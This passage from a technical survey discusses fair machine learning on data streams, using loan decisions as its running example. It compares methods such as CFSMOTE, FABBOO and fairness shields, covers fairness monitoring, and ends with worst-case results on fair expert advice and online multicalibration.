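CFSMOTE applies a flip test to each record, real or synthetic, before the classifier trains on it. The test compares the classifier's prediction for the record with its prediction for a copy in which only the person's sex is changed. If the two predictions differ, CFSMOTE leaves the record out of training.

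This test can miss indirect discrimination, because it changes only one feature. Adult also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing a married man's sex produces a woman who is still listed as a husband. The test could also stop a classifier from correcting itself. If a tree based its decisions entirely on sex and supplied the predictions for its own test, every applicant would fail the test and the tree would learn nothing more. CFSMOTE has a partial safeguard, since another ADWIN detector resets the classifier when its error rises. But a tree whose error had been equally high from the start would not trigger a reset.

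Lammers and colleagues ran CFSMOTE and C-SMOTE on ten random orders of each dataset. On Adult, CFSMOTE reduced the parity gap from 30.8 points to 20.2 and the equal opportunity gap from 12.2 to 3.0, but balanced accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.1%. On Census, the equal opportunity gap fell from 9.0 points to 1.3, and balanced accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.1%. The order of arrival mattered more for CFSMOTE, whose parity gap on Adult had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the ten runs, compared with 1.5 for C-SMOTE.

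They conclude that CFSMOTE simply preserves the disparity in the data, since its 20.2-point gap is close to the 19.5-point gap in Adult's labels. But only about half of CFSMOTE's gap follows from the difference in labels. CFSMOTE accepted about 74% of high earners and 22% of low earners. If these rates had been the same for men and women, the decision gap would have been about $0.52 \times 19.5$, or 10 points. Most of the other 10 points arose because CFSMOTE's acceptance rate was 12.4 percentage points higher for low-earning men than for low-earning women.

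### CFSMOTE against FABBOO and FAHT

In *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning* (2025), Lammers, Vaquet and colleagues complain that researchers mostly judge each fair stream learner by the one fairness score it optimizes. The CFSMOTE experiments compare several scores, and the table shows the results for Adult. All differences between men and women are in percentage points. The flip score measures how much switching a person's sex affects the predictions.

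| | CFSMOTE | FABBOO for equal opportunity | FABBOO for parity | FAHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.2% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 70.6% |
| High earners identified | 75.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 47.6% |
| Parity gap | 20.8 | 18.3 | 0.2 | 17.2 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 2.3 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 22.0 |
| False positive rate gap | 11.2 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Flip score | 3.3 | 8.5 | 30.3 | 1.3 |

CFSMOTE does better here than in the comparison with C-SMOTE because Lammers and colleagues combined it with a forest of ten trees instead of a single tree.

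When FABBOO is set for parity, it almost eliminates the parity gap, but its equal opportunity gap is 18.4 points and its flip score is far higher than any other. High earners are much rarer among women in the Adult dataset, so accepting men and women at equal rates means accepting women more often than men with the same label. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one trusts the labels.

FAHT has the lowest flip score, but its small gap in false positive rates is partly a result of how seldom it accepts anyone.

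CFSMOTE finds the most high earners. Its advantage is larger on Census, where it identified 79.7% of them, compared with 69.3% for FABBOO set for equal opportunity. But that version of FABBOO had smaller gaps in both error rates on both datasets. On Census, its equal opportunity gap was 1.8 points and its false positive rate gap was 1.1 points, compared with 4.8 and 4.1 for CFSMOTE. A lender that wants equalized odds would do better with FABBOO if it can accept a separate threshold for women.

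### What the lender must store and know

These methods differ most in what they keep about past applicants.

| | Kept about individuals | What it must know about groups | Can sex alone change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEI | 1,000 complete records | Which group is disadvantaged | Yes, if the classifier uses sex |
| FARF | No records | Which group is favoured | Yes, if the trees use sex |
| FABBOO | Up to 2,000 people with positive labels | Which group is protected | Yes, by design |
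| Online naive Bayes | No records | Each person's group | Yes, by design |
| Fair Sampling over Stream | All records since the last drift | Which group is disadvantaged | Yes, if the classifier uses sex |
| CFSMOTE | All records since the last drift | Each person's group | Yes, but the flip test discourages it |

CFSMOTE's windows keep every applicant since ADWIN last detected a change, and a shuffled dataset has no real changes to detect. Unless ADWIN raised a false alarm, CFSMOTE ended each Adult run with all 48,842 people in memory. For Census, it would have held 299,285 people with 40 features each, or about 12 million values. It processed the data in order, but its memory use wasn't bounded in these tests.

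A lender could limit the size of the windows, but they would then contain few examples of the rarest subgroup. The last 1,000 people in a shuffled Census stream would include about 13 high-earning women, from whom CFSMOTE would have to generate about 450 synthetic examples. Fair Sampling over Stream has the same problem.

FABBOO needs much less memory than storing all 2,000 people in its window would take, because it uses only the scores of the women it wrongly refused and could discard their other features. FARF stores no applicants' data, but it may have to store a standby tree for every tree in the forest, and its ADWIN detectors keep summaries of recent accuracy and fairness.

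FABBOO and the online naive Bayes method need to know an applicant's sex when they make a decision, because their corrections treat men and women differently. With the other methods, the lender could use sex to correct the training data and leave it out of the features. No decision could then depend on sex alone, though income, occupation or marital status could still stand in for it. CFSMOTE's flip test would also become pointless, since flipping a feature the classifier doesn't use never changes a prediction.

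For a lender that may not keep records, the fixed-weight version of FARF and the online naive Bayes method are the most practical of these options. FARF suits a lender that wants one rule for everyone and knows which group needs help. The naive Bayes method can respond when a different group becomes disadvantaged, but only by giving otherwise identical men and women different odds.

### Work from 2026

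*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) learns online which of several classifiers to use, without changing the training examples or thresholds. Its regret bounds account for how common each sensitive group is, which matters because the learner gets fewer chances to judge a classifier on a small group. *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses covariate shift between the training data and the people a classifier later serves, which is a different problem from updating after every applicant.

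*Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning* (Lammers, Hinder and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant new result for this section, a way to measure the fairness of these methods. It uses a detector to split a stream wherever the mix of labels and sensitive groups changes, then computes the gap within each segment and averages the results. On a version of Adult with artificial changes, the parity gap was 3.1 points over the whole stream but 28.4 points by this measure. Splitting the stream at the true points of change gave almost exactly the same result. But on a smaller set of student records with a weaker change, the detector found nothing to split, and the score stayed at 1.0 point instead of 2.1.

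A cumulative gap of 3.1 points would look like a success for most of these methods. FARF's default version and FABBOO also use the cumulative gap to decide when to correct. If women did worse for most of a stream and then began doing better than men, both methods would keep helping women until the cumulative gap closed.

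## Overriding individual decisions to guarantee parity

FARF and FABBOO push the cumulative gap towards zero, but neither can guarantee that it will be below a given limit on a given date. A fairness shield is a separate program that provides this guarantee by checking each of the classifier's recommendations before the lender acts on it and reversing some of them. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box. The shield's only inputs are the applicant's group, the recommendation and the cost of reversing it, so a lender could attach one to any of the stream learners described so far.

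### Working backwards from the last applicant

The lender chooses a horizon of $T$ applicants and a tolerance $\kappa$, such as 10 percentage points. The shield must ensure that the parity gap is at most $\kappa$ at the end of every possible sequence of $T$ applicants. Among the rules that achieve this, it uses the one with the lowest expected cost of overrides.

Cano and colleagues find this rule by working backwards. Let $n$ stand for the numbers of men and women so far and how many of each the lender accepted, and let $v(n)$ be the lowest expected cost from that point on. After the last applicant, $v(n)$ is 0 if the gap is within the tolerance and infinite if it is not. Before that,

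$$v(n) = \sum_{x}\theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(n_{\text{follow}}),\; c + v(n_{\text{override}})\,\}$$

where $x$ is a possible next case (a group, a recommendation and an override cost $c$), $\theta(x)$ is its probability, and $n_{\text{follow}}$ and $n_{\text{override}}$ are the counts that result from following or reversing the recommendation.

The four counts can replace the full history because the final gap depends only on them and the method assumes that past decisions don't affect who applies next. Two histories with the same counts therefore have the same possible futures, with the same penalties for overrides. If every override carries the same penalty, this reduces about $10^{90}$ possible histories of 100 applicants to 4.6 million combinations of counts. The number of combinations still grows with the fourth power of the number of applicants, so 1,000 applicants would require 42 billion.

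### Four applicants by hand

Suppose a lender knows that the applicants will be a man, a woman, another man and another woman, in that order. The classifier recommends a loan for 60% of men and 40% of women, each override has a penalty of 1, and the two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points. With two people in each group, each acceptance rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the lender must accept equal numbers of men and women. The table shows the expected number of overrides still to come.

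| Accepted men minus accepted women | Before the 1st decision | Before the 2nd | Before the 3rd | Before the 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | | | 0.80 | Too late |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 1 | | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The calculation starts with the last column. If equal numbers of men and women have been accepted when the last woman applies, the shield must refuse her, which requires an override 40% of the time. If the men are one ahead, it must accept her, which requires an override 60% of the time.

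If the numbers are equal when the second man applies, the shield can follow either recommendation, and the expected cost is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If the men are one ahead, it must reject him, because one woman can't make up a difference of two. The cost is then 0.6 for him and 0.6 for the woman after him.

Overriding early decisions increases the expected cost in this example. If the classifier recommends the first man, following the recommendation has an expected cost of 0.93, while reversing it has an expected cost of $1 + 0.63 = 1.63$.

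### Who bears a late correction

In this example the shield never overrides the first two decisions, but it overrides the third 28% of the time and the fourth 53% of the time. Waiting reduces the number of overrides because chance often closes the gap, but when it doesn't, the shield has to override decisions about the last applicants. The first three decisions determine the last woman's result, so her application has no effect on it. In 39% of sequences she gets a loan that the classifier would have refused, and in 14% she is refused one that it recommended. If both men apply before both women, the expected number of overrides is still 0.81, but all of them affect women.

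The correction is harsher if a lender turns on a shield late. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues point out that each new decision can move an average over $t$ decisions by at most $1/t$. Suppose the lender has accepted 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,000 of 10,000 women, and must halve the 10-point gap within the next 500 men and 500 women. Even if it accepted all 500 women, it could accept at most 25 of the men. Compared with the old rates, 400 more women and at least 125 fewer men would get loans, because of earlier decisions about other people.

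Cano and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty for an override when the classifier is less certain, which would shift the correction to borderline applicants. However, their experiments used a constant penalty. The penalty also stops affecting decisions near the end of a horizon if the only alternative to an override is missing the target.

The guarantee can also distort early decisions. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants are men. The last applicant may be the only woman, in which case the women's acceptance rate would be either 0% or 100%. With a tolerance of 10 points, the shield must therefore have accepted at most 9 or at least 90 of the men before the last applicant arrives. Cano and colleagues discuss a similar case and say that such lopsided orders are rare in most applications.

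### From one horizon to many

A shield that guarantees parity over one horizon may not guarantee periodic parity, which at every check covers all decisions since the start of the stream. Suppose a lender restarts the same shield after every 100 applicants. In the first period it refuses 1 man and 99 women, and in the second it accepts 99 men and 1 woman. The gap in acceptance rates is zero within each period, but over both periods the lender has accepted 99% of the men and 1% of the women. Cano and colleagues prove that reusing the shield preserves periodic parity if equal numbers of men and women apply in every period.

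A stricter version keeps both groups' acceptance rates within a fixed band, such as 20% to 30%, in every period. The overall rates then stay within the band, because they are weighted averages of the per-period rates. For a 10-point band, the method needs at least ten men and ten women per period, and someone has to decide in advance roughly how many people the lender will accept.

The third version, the dynamic shield, calculates a new rule at the start of each period from the counts so far. Even this can fail if one group is very small. Suppose the lender has accepted 1 of 2 men and 49 of 98 women, the tolerance is 5 points, and the next 99 applicants are women. If the hundredth is also a woman, the women's rate has to end up between 45% and 55%. If the hundredth is a man, the men's rate becomes 33% or 67%, and the women's rate has to be within 5 points of that. No shield can prepare for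 both. (The paper gives this example with a tolerance of 10 points, but a women's rate of 58% would then cover both cases.)

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, which covers the same shields in more detail, Cano Córdoba (2025) explains that once the band and dynamic versions can no longer guarantee the target, they stop intervening until the next period.

### What the shields achieved in tests

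Cano and colleagues tested their shields on Adult, COMPAS and two bank datasets, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained classifiers in five ways, four of them designed to improve fairness, and set tolerances from 5 to 20 points. Computing the shield took about 1 second and 30 megabytes for parity over 100 applicants. It took 1.5 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes for equal opportunity over 75 applicants, because that shield needs six counters instead of four. This memory use is modest for a bank's server but far more than the 128 kibibytes of the smallest stream learners.

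Without a shield, the classifiers missed the parity target in more than 40% of runs and the equal opportunity target in 65%. With a shield, they met both targets every time. But a miss didn't always mean that the classifier was biased. If the lender in the earlier example accepts everyone with a probability of 30%, chance alone produces a gap of more than 10 points between the acceptance rates of 50 men and 50 women about 23% of the time. The shield would correct these gaps too. Cano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since regulators assess the decisions a lender actually made over a limited period.

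With a 10-point tolerance and ordinary classifiers, enforcing parity reduced accuracy by 0.5% to 9% of its original value. Enforcing equal opportunity caused much larger losses, of 3% to 59%. The largest were on German Credit, where accuracy fell from about 75% to between 31% and 34%. Refusing every applicant would have given 30% accuracy, so the shield probably refused nearly everyone. One likely reason is that an applicant's true label isn't available at the time of the decision, so the shield has to allow for every possible set of labels.

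The experiments on repeated periods used ordinary classifiers and ten periods of 50 applicants each. The table shows how often the conditions for each guarantee held and how often the shield met its target.

| | Parity: conditions held | Parity: target met | Equal opportunity: conditions held | Equal opportunity: target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield reused | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed band | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
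| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

The dynamic shield also lost the least accuracy when enforcing parity, about 0.5% to 2% at a 10-point tolerance. Cano Córdoba found that most of its losses occurred in the early periods. The correction therefore tends to fall on late applicants within a period, but over the whole stream it can fall on early ones, who apply while the totals are small and the gap is volatile.

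### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The calculation needs $\theta$, the distribution of future cases, which a lender rarely knows. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a limitation of shields, which it says "require precise knowledge of the probability distributions". *Fairness Shields*, which has three of the same authors, takes the milder position that a wrong distribution can lead to worse choices about which decisions to override but can't break the guarantee.

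For a single horizon, the milder position is right, because the distribution only has to give each kind of case some chance of occurring. Missing the target has infinite cost, which outweighs everything else however small its probability, so the shield avoids every path on which it might miss. In their experiments, Cano and colleagues used a very crude distribution, in which the classifier recommended acceptance half the time for both groups. The shields still met every single-horizon target, though a better estimate might have reduced the loss of accuracy. In the four-applicant example, this assumption leads to the same decisions as the true probabilities.

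Drift therefore makes a single-horizon guarantee more burdensome to keep but doesn't break it. Guarantees over repeated periods are more vulnerable, because a change in who applies can leave too few members of one group for the guarantee to hold. Decisions may also influence who applies later. Cano and colleagues say their recursion could be adapted to this, but they leave the details to future work. The adaptation would need a model of how the population responds, which a lender facing unexpected drift doesn't have.

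### Energy shields: frequent small corrections

A lender that can tolerate occasionally missing the target doesn't need such a strict rule. *Algorithmic Fairness* proposes intervening only when the chance of reaching the target without further intervention falls below a chosen level, such as 90%. But as printed, the rule reverses the current decision whenever the chance is too low, even if the reversal lowers it further. For ten tosses of a fair coin and a target of exactly five heads, the rule reaches the target only 49% of the time, so the claimed 90% guarantee is false.

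Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, take a different approach. They criticize earlier shields for switching abruptly between no control and full control, and for leaving the gap close to its limit. An energy shield overrides at random, with a probability that rises with the gap. When men are ahead, it reverses acceptances of men and refusals of women with probability $\zeta(G)$, where $G$ is the current cumulative gap. The function $\zeta$ is shaped like a bowl and equals zero at a chosen gap, the pivot. If the classifier's own gap is $d$, the cumulative gap settles where

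$$G = d - (1+d)\,\zeta(G)$$

Suppose the classifier accepts 50% of men and 30% of women, the pivot is zero, and $\zeta(G) = 1-e^{-128G^2}$. The gap then settles at about 3.4 points, with the shield reversing 14% of men's acceptances and 14% of women's refusals. The gap doesn't reach zero because the shield stops reversing decisions at the pivot, while the classifier keeps favouring men. To reach zero, the lender would have to set the pivot at a gap in women's favour, and it would need to know $d$ to calculate how large that gap should be.

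This settling is the long-term guarantee: if the classifier's acceptance rates are constant, the gap converges to the chosen value with probability one. The short-term guarantee limits the chance of being outside a tolerated range at any given time. If men and women are equally common, the gap settles at zero and the tolerated range is 10 points either way, this chance after $t$ applicants is at most

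$$2e^{-t/6400}$$

plus a small allowance for uneven arrivals. The first term falls below 5% only after about 24,000 applicants. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose early on, so their design procedure computes the early probabilities exactly. The theorem also requires the classifier's own gap to lie within the tolerated range, so it doesn't cover the classifiers that most need correction.

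They compared energy shields with the two better periodic shields on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with 500 people per run.

| | Average gap after a third of the run | Average gap at the end | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Same shield reused | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic shield | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

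The energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but it also had a stricter long-term target of 7.5 points, while the others only had to stay within 15. The dynamic shield met its 15-point limit with about a quarter as many overrides as the energy shield.

When the classifier's behaviour is unknown but constant, an energy shield can estimate it from past recommendations and reach its long-term target. If the behaviour drifts, Cano and colleagues guarantee only that the long-run share stays within a range, and they prove this for a single share, such as the share of advertisements that go to one of two companies. With $\zeta(s) = 4(s-0.5)^2$, where $s$ is the share so far, that range is 25% to 75%. Steeper functions narrow the range but override more often. In a simulation where the classifier's preference rose and fell regularly, the shields helped to keep the share near its target.

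Energy shields suit a lender with little computer memory because they need only the four counts and a formula while they run. Once the gap has settled, they spread the correction evenly over the stream, so the last applicant is no worse off than the others. But the overrides continue as long as the classifier favours one group, and if two men with identical applications apply on the same day, the shield may randomly deny a loan to only one of them.

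### Monitoring without intervening

A lender may prefer to find out whether its classifier is unfair before reversing anyone's decision. The four counts give the past gap exactly, but they don't show how much of it is due to chance. A monitor estimates the underlying acceptance rates and how uncertain they are. If a group's rate is constant, then after $t$ decisions about that group the estimate is within

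$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. After 1,000 decisions, the 95% margin is 4.3 points. This applies to one check at a time chosen in advance. A lender that checks after every decision will eventually see a false alarm, so Henzinger and colleagues also provide wider margins that hold at all times simultaneously. With a formula of this kind from *Algorithmic Fairness*, the margin after 1,000 decisions is 9.4 points. The gap between two groups is less certain still, because the errors in both rates can add up.

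Drift can make these margins misleading. Suppose a classifier alternates between long phases of equal length, accepting 90% of a group in one and 10% in the next. A monitor that assumes a constant rate may report 90% with a narrow margin, although the long-run rate is 50%. Henzinger and colleagues allow for this with a margin that depends on how quickly the system moves between phases, but the user has to supply a bound on that speed. With no restriction on how the system can change, no monitor can predict its long-run behaviour, since a classifier that has refused everyone so far might start accepting everyone tomorrow.

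*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) reduces early false alarms by adding imaginary cases to each group. In a simulated hiring test, each group started with 24 imaginary applicants, half of them accepted. If the company then accepts 2 of the first 10 women, the estimated acceptance rate for women is 14 out of 34, or 41%, instead of 20%. The monitor raised constant alarms from about the 85th time step for a company that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, and no alarms for one that accepted 50% of each.

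Baumeister and colleagues also replayed the real COMPAS records, in which a tool predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. To compare error rates, the monitor must keep some information about each defendant until those two years are over. Once the first outcomes were known, it detected unequal false positive rates between black and white defendants in less than a month. They consider the two-year wait relatively unimportant because such tools stay in use for a long time. But the screenings took place in 2013 and 2014, so by the time the monitor detected the disparity in early 2015, the tool had already assessed everyone in the dataset.

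## What can be guaranteed when the order of arrival is not random

A fairness shield can meet its target for any order of arrival, but it may have to refuse almost everyone to do so. Researchers in online learning theory have found that when a lender can assume nothing about who will apply next, it may be unable to be both fair and accurate under equalized odds, even if it only has to choose between two fair predictors. Some other definitions of fairness are easier to satisfy.

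### Prediction with expert advice

In the standard model, the lender uses a fixed list of $d$ predictors, called experts, instead of training a classifier. For each applicant, it sets the probability of following each predictor. It then sees the label, and therefore which predictors were right. Guarantees have to hold for the worst possible sequence, so the sequence is described as chosen by an "adversary". An oblivious adversary knows how the lender's algorithm works but fixes the sequence in advance. An adaptive adversary can choose each label in response to what has happened so far.

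The classic algorithm for this problem is multiplicative weights. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1, and each error multiplies its weight by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. For each applicant, the lender follows one predictor, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable $\eta$, regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{T\ln d}$ on every sequence. With ten predictors and a million applicants, this bound is about 1,500 more errors than the best predictor makes, ignoring constants, or 0.15% of decisions.

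Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, studied how combining predictors affects fairness when each predictor is fair by itself. If applicants arrive in random order, preserving fairness is easy because the lender soon identifies the best predictor and keeps using it. But if the labels change over time, a low-regret learner may have to switch predictors, which can affect one group more than the other.

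### Two fair predictors that combine unfairly

Suppose 2,000 women and 2,000 men apply for loans, with the two groups mixed at random. Half of each group would repay, but all the men who would repay apply in the second half of the stream.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Women who would repay | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Men who would repay | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Errors of the always-negative predictor | 500 | 1,500 |
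| Errors of the noisy predictor | Just over 500 | Just over 500 |

The always-negative predictor rejects every applicant. The noisy predictor is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time, whatever the applicant's sex or label. Both satisfy equalized odds. The false negative rate for both sexes is 100% with the always-negative predictor and about 25% with the noisy one. The learner ignores sex, so at any moment it treats men and women alike.

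In the first half, the always-negative predictor makes slightly fewer errors than the noisy predictor, and the learner has no evidence that men will start to repay. If it used the noisy predictor for a substantial part of the first half, the adversary could send only defaulters from then on. The always-negative predictor would make no further errors, and the learner's regret would be proportional to the length of the stream. A low-regret learner must therefore refuse nearly everyone in the first half.

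By the halfway point, the learner has made about 500 errors, almost as many as the noisy predictor would have made, so it has no room for extra errors. The always-negative predictor is now wrong about 75% of applicants and the noisy one about 25%, so each use of the always-negative predictor adds half an error on average. The learner must therefore switch to the noisy predictor almost at once.

Half of the women who would repay applied before the switch and half after it. All the men who would repay applied after it. The false negative rates are therefore close to

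$$\text{women: } \tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac58, \qquad \text{men: } \tfrac14$$

and the gap is 3/8, or 37.5 points. Blum and colleagues prove that every low-regret learner that ignores the group can be brought as close to this gap as the adversary likes. Statistical parity suffers too. The learner accepts about 25% of women and 37.5% of men, although both groups repay equally often and either predictor alone would have accepted them at equal rates.

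### Using the group can also fail

In this example, a lender that considered applicants' sex would do better. It would see early on that the noisy predictor makes about 250 errors per 1,000 women, compared with 500 for the always-negative predictor, so it would stop refusing every woman.

Blum and colleagues have a second theorem for such lenders, with stronger conditions. Women make up a share $b$ of applicants, where $b$ is below 49%, and the adversary is adaptive. One predictor accepts everyone and the other refuses everyone. In roughly the first 1% of the stream, all men would default, and a woman would repay only if the lender already had about a 99% chance of refusing her. After that, all men would repay and no women would.

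The lender could try to protect itself by always giving women more than a 1% chance of acceptance. But then every woman would default, and the lender would make more errors than the predictor that refuses everyone. It must therefore sometimes be 99% certain of refusing, and the only women who would repay are the ones it treats that way. Their false negative rate is about 99%. Later, accepting everyone is right about all the men, so the lender can't go on refusing most of them. The proof arrives at a gap of nearly

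$$\frac{0.49-0.99b}{1-b}$$

which is 36.5 points when 20% of applicants are women. The true gap in that case is larger. The proof allows the lender to be wrong about half of all applicants, but the predictor that accepts everyone is wrong about only 21%, and using that figure gives a gap of more than 70 points.

The theorem doesn't settle the case of equal-sized groups, and its gap shrinks to almost nothing as $b$ approaches 49%. It also guarantees very few women who would repay, about 20 in a million applicants when $b$ is 20%. The least realistic condition is that labels depend on the lender's confidence. Fraudsters who wait until a lender becomes lax behave a little like this, but most borrowers' ability to repay doesn't depend on how likely the lender was to refuse them.

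### Equal error rates, and the price of learning quickly

A different standard, equalized error rates, requires the lender to be wrong about the same share of men as of women, counting both kinds of error together. Blum and colleagues prove that a lender can preserve this by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. If $L$ is the number of errors the best predictor makes in a group, the expected number $\hat L$ that the learner makes there satisfies

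$$(1-4\eta)\,L \;\le\; \hat L \;\le\; (1+\eta)\,L+\frac{\ln d}{\eta}$$

By assumption, the best predictor has the same error rate for men and women, so both learners end up near the same rate. This holds for any order of people and labels. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points with ten predictors, the proof needs a learning rate of 0.0083 and about 33,000 people in each group.

The left-hand inequality means that the learner does hardly any better than the best predictor, and the proof depends on this. In the earlier example, the men's learner refuses everyone in the first half and makes no errors, while the noisy predictor makes 250. When men start to repay, the learner keeps refusing them until it has made as many errors as the noisy predictor, which takes 333 men. It then switches and makes about 167 more errors, for a total of 500 out of 2,000. The women's learner uses the noisy predictor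 almost from the start and also makes about 500 errors out of 2,000. Both groups therefore have an error rate of 25%, but the false negative rate is 25% for women and 50% for men.

A faster learner would have adapted to the change within a few dozen men. Its error rate would have been only 12.5% for men but still 25% for women, which breaks the standard. Blum and colleagues prove that learners able to track even a couple of changes can end up with a gap of nearly 50 percentage points, so the learner has to be "good but not too good". Equality here makes predictions worse for men without improving them for any woman. Because the learner can't adapt too well, this guarantee doesn't extend to stream learners that use ADWIN to react quickly to drift.

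Separate learners are necessary too. Suppose applicants arrive in four equal blocks, as in a stream sorted by sex.

| Block | Applicants | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | Predictor X | Predictor Y |
| 2 | Men | Predictor Y | Predictor X |
| 3 | Women | Predictor Y | Predictor X |
| 4 | Men | Predictor X | Predictor Y |

Each predictor is wrong about half of the women and half of the men. When a block of women starts, the two predictors have made equally many errors, and a single shared learner quickly finds the right one. When a block of men starts, the wrong predictor has made fewer errors, and this remains true until the block ends. The learner is therefore right about almost every woman and wrong about almost every man. Its overall error rate is still 50%, the same as either predictor's, so it has almost no regret.

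Equalizing error rates is also a weak standard because it treats wrongly accepting someone the same as wrongly refusing them. If half of each group would repay, a lender that accepts all men and refuses all women is wrong about half of each group and so meets the standard. Blum and colleagues give the same example for college admissions and recommend the standard only where all mistakes are about equally serious.

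### Serving each group as well as its best predictor

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, dropped the requirement of equality between groups. They argue that a patient wants the right treatment, and that deliberately treating one group worse to match another helps nobody. Their standard is low regret within each group, which means the lender should do nearly as well for women as the best predictor for women does. The same standard applies to every group on the lender's list, even when groups overlap, as women, people under 30 and immigrants do.

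A lender could run a separate learner for every combination of groups, but 20 overlapping groups have over a million combinations. Blum and Lykouris use sleeping experts instead. They make a copy of each predictor for each group, and the copy is "awake" only when a member of that group applies. An existing algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, keeps regret low against every copy over the rounds in which it is awake. For a group with $T_g$ members, and $N$ copies in all, regret is of the order

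$$\sqrt{T_g\ln N}$$

Ignoring constants, this is about 230 errors, or 2.3%, for a group of 10,000 when there are ten predictors, 20 groups and one extra set of copies for the whole population. For a group of 100, it is 23 errors, or 23%, which gives the group little protection.

The method works because an error about one person counts equally for every group that person belongs to. Under other measures of error, the goal can be impossible. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each and share 20 of them. The 80 people only in A all repay, the 80 only in B all default, and half of the shared 20 repay, but the lender cannot predict which. Suppose also that each group's error is the average of its false positive and false negative rates. A's error could be 5.6% if the lender refused the shared 20, and B's could be 5.6% if it accepted them. But all of A's defaulters and all of B's repayers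 are among those 20, so if the lender accepts them with probability $p$, A's false positive rate is $p$ and B's false negative rate is $1-p$. One group's error is therefore at least 25%. The same conflict arises in a fixed dataset, so the order of arrival does not cause it.

Copying every predictor is also impractical when there are infinitely many, as in the class of all linear models. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, train one learner per group, using only that group's members, and combine the learners with a sleeping-experts algorithm. Combining them adds regret of order $\sqrt{T_g\ln|G|}$, where $|G|$ is the number of groups. They tested this on predicting medical costs, with groups based on age, sex, smoking and body mass index. Every group had lower regret than under a single linear regression trained on everyone.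 This remained true when they sorted the people by age, and when they sorted an artificial dataset by one of its group attributes. The tests measured squared error, so they show better predictions for each group but not whether the groups were treated equally.

If there are too many groups to list, the known efficient methods need further assumptions. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (Deng, Hsu and Liu, 2024) achieves sublinear regret if applicants are independent draws from one population, if the adversary's choice of features is partly random, or if the lender knows in advance which sets of features can occur. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) derives multi-group regret bounds from a general method for pursuing many objectives at once, and *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) uses sleeping experts to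 obtain guarantees for fixed datasets.

### Forecasts that are accurate within every group

A lender may want a probability of repayment instead of a yes or no. Forecasts are calibrated if 70% of applicants with a 70% forecast repay, and likewise for every other forecast value. Multicalibration requires this within every group on a given list. A group's error is the sum, over all forecast values, of the absolute difference between forecast and actual repayments. The multicalibration error is the largest group error.

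Known algorithms keep this error to the order of $T^{2/3}$ for any sequence, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from balancing rounding error against chance error. If the lender rounds its forecasts to $m$ values, rounding contributes an error of up to about $T/m$, while chance contributes about $\sqrt{T/m}$ at each value, or $\sqrt{mT}$ in total. Increasing $m$ therefore reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. With a million applicants and 100 values, both are about 10,000, or one percentage point per applicant.

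*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do essentially better in general. Plain calibration, without groups, is strictly easier, and its best possible rate lies between $T^{0.544}$ and slightly less than $T^{2/3}$. The proof for multicalibration needs only three groups if membership may depend on the forecast, as in "people whose forecast is much too high". If membership depends only on an applicant's features, the number of groups has to grow with the length of the stream. A lender that compares only men and women can run a separate forecaster for each and get the same rate as for plain calibration.

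In the hard sequences used in these proofs, the labels are independent random draws, and the features reveal each person's true probability of repayment. The difficulty comes from noise spread over many different probabilities, so putting people in random order wouldn't remove it.

The error can grow more slowly when the population is simpler. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts with a single forecast value, 50%, and splits the range in half whenever the lender has used a value so often that rounding adds more error than chance. Without groups, if the repayment rate is constant within each of $J$ periods, the error is of the order $\sqrt{JT}$. With a million applicants, that is 1,000 for one period, about 3,200 for ten and 10,000 for a hundred, which is no better than the worst case. The algorithm doesn't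 need to know when the periods begin. With groups, how fast the error grows depends on how well simple rules based on the groups can predict changes in the repayment rate.

The worst case is harder when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) gives a rate of $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is now one less than the number of outcomes. If the lender distinguishes loans repaid on time, repaid late and never repaid, the rate is $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 for a million applicants. An algorithm can also do better on simpler sequences here, without advance information that they are simple.

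### Parity when labels follow no pattern

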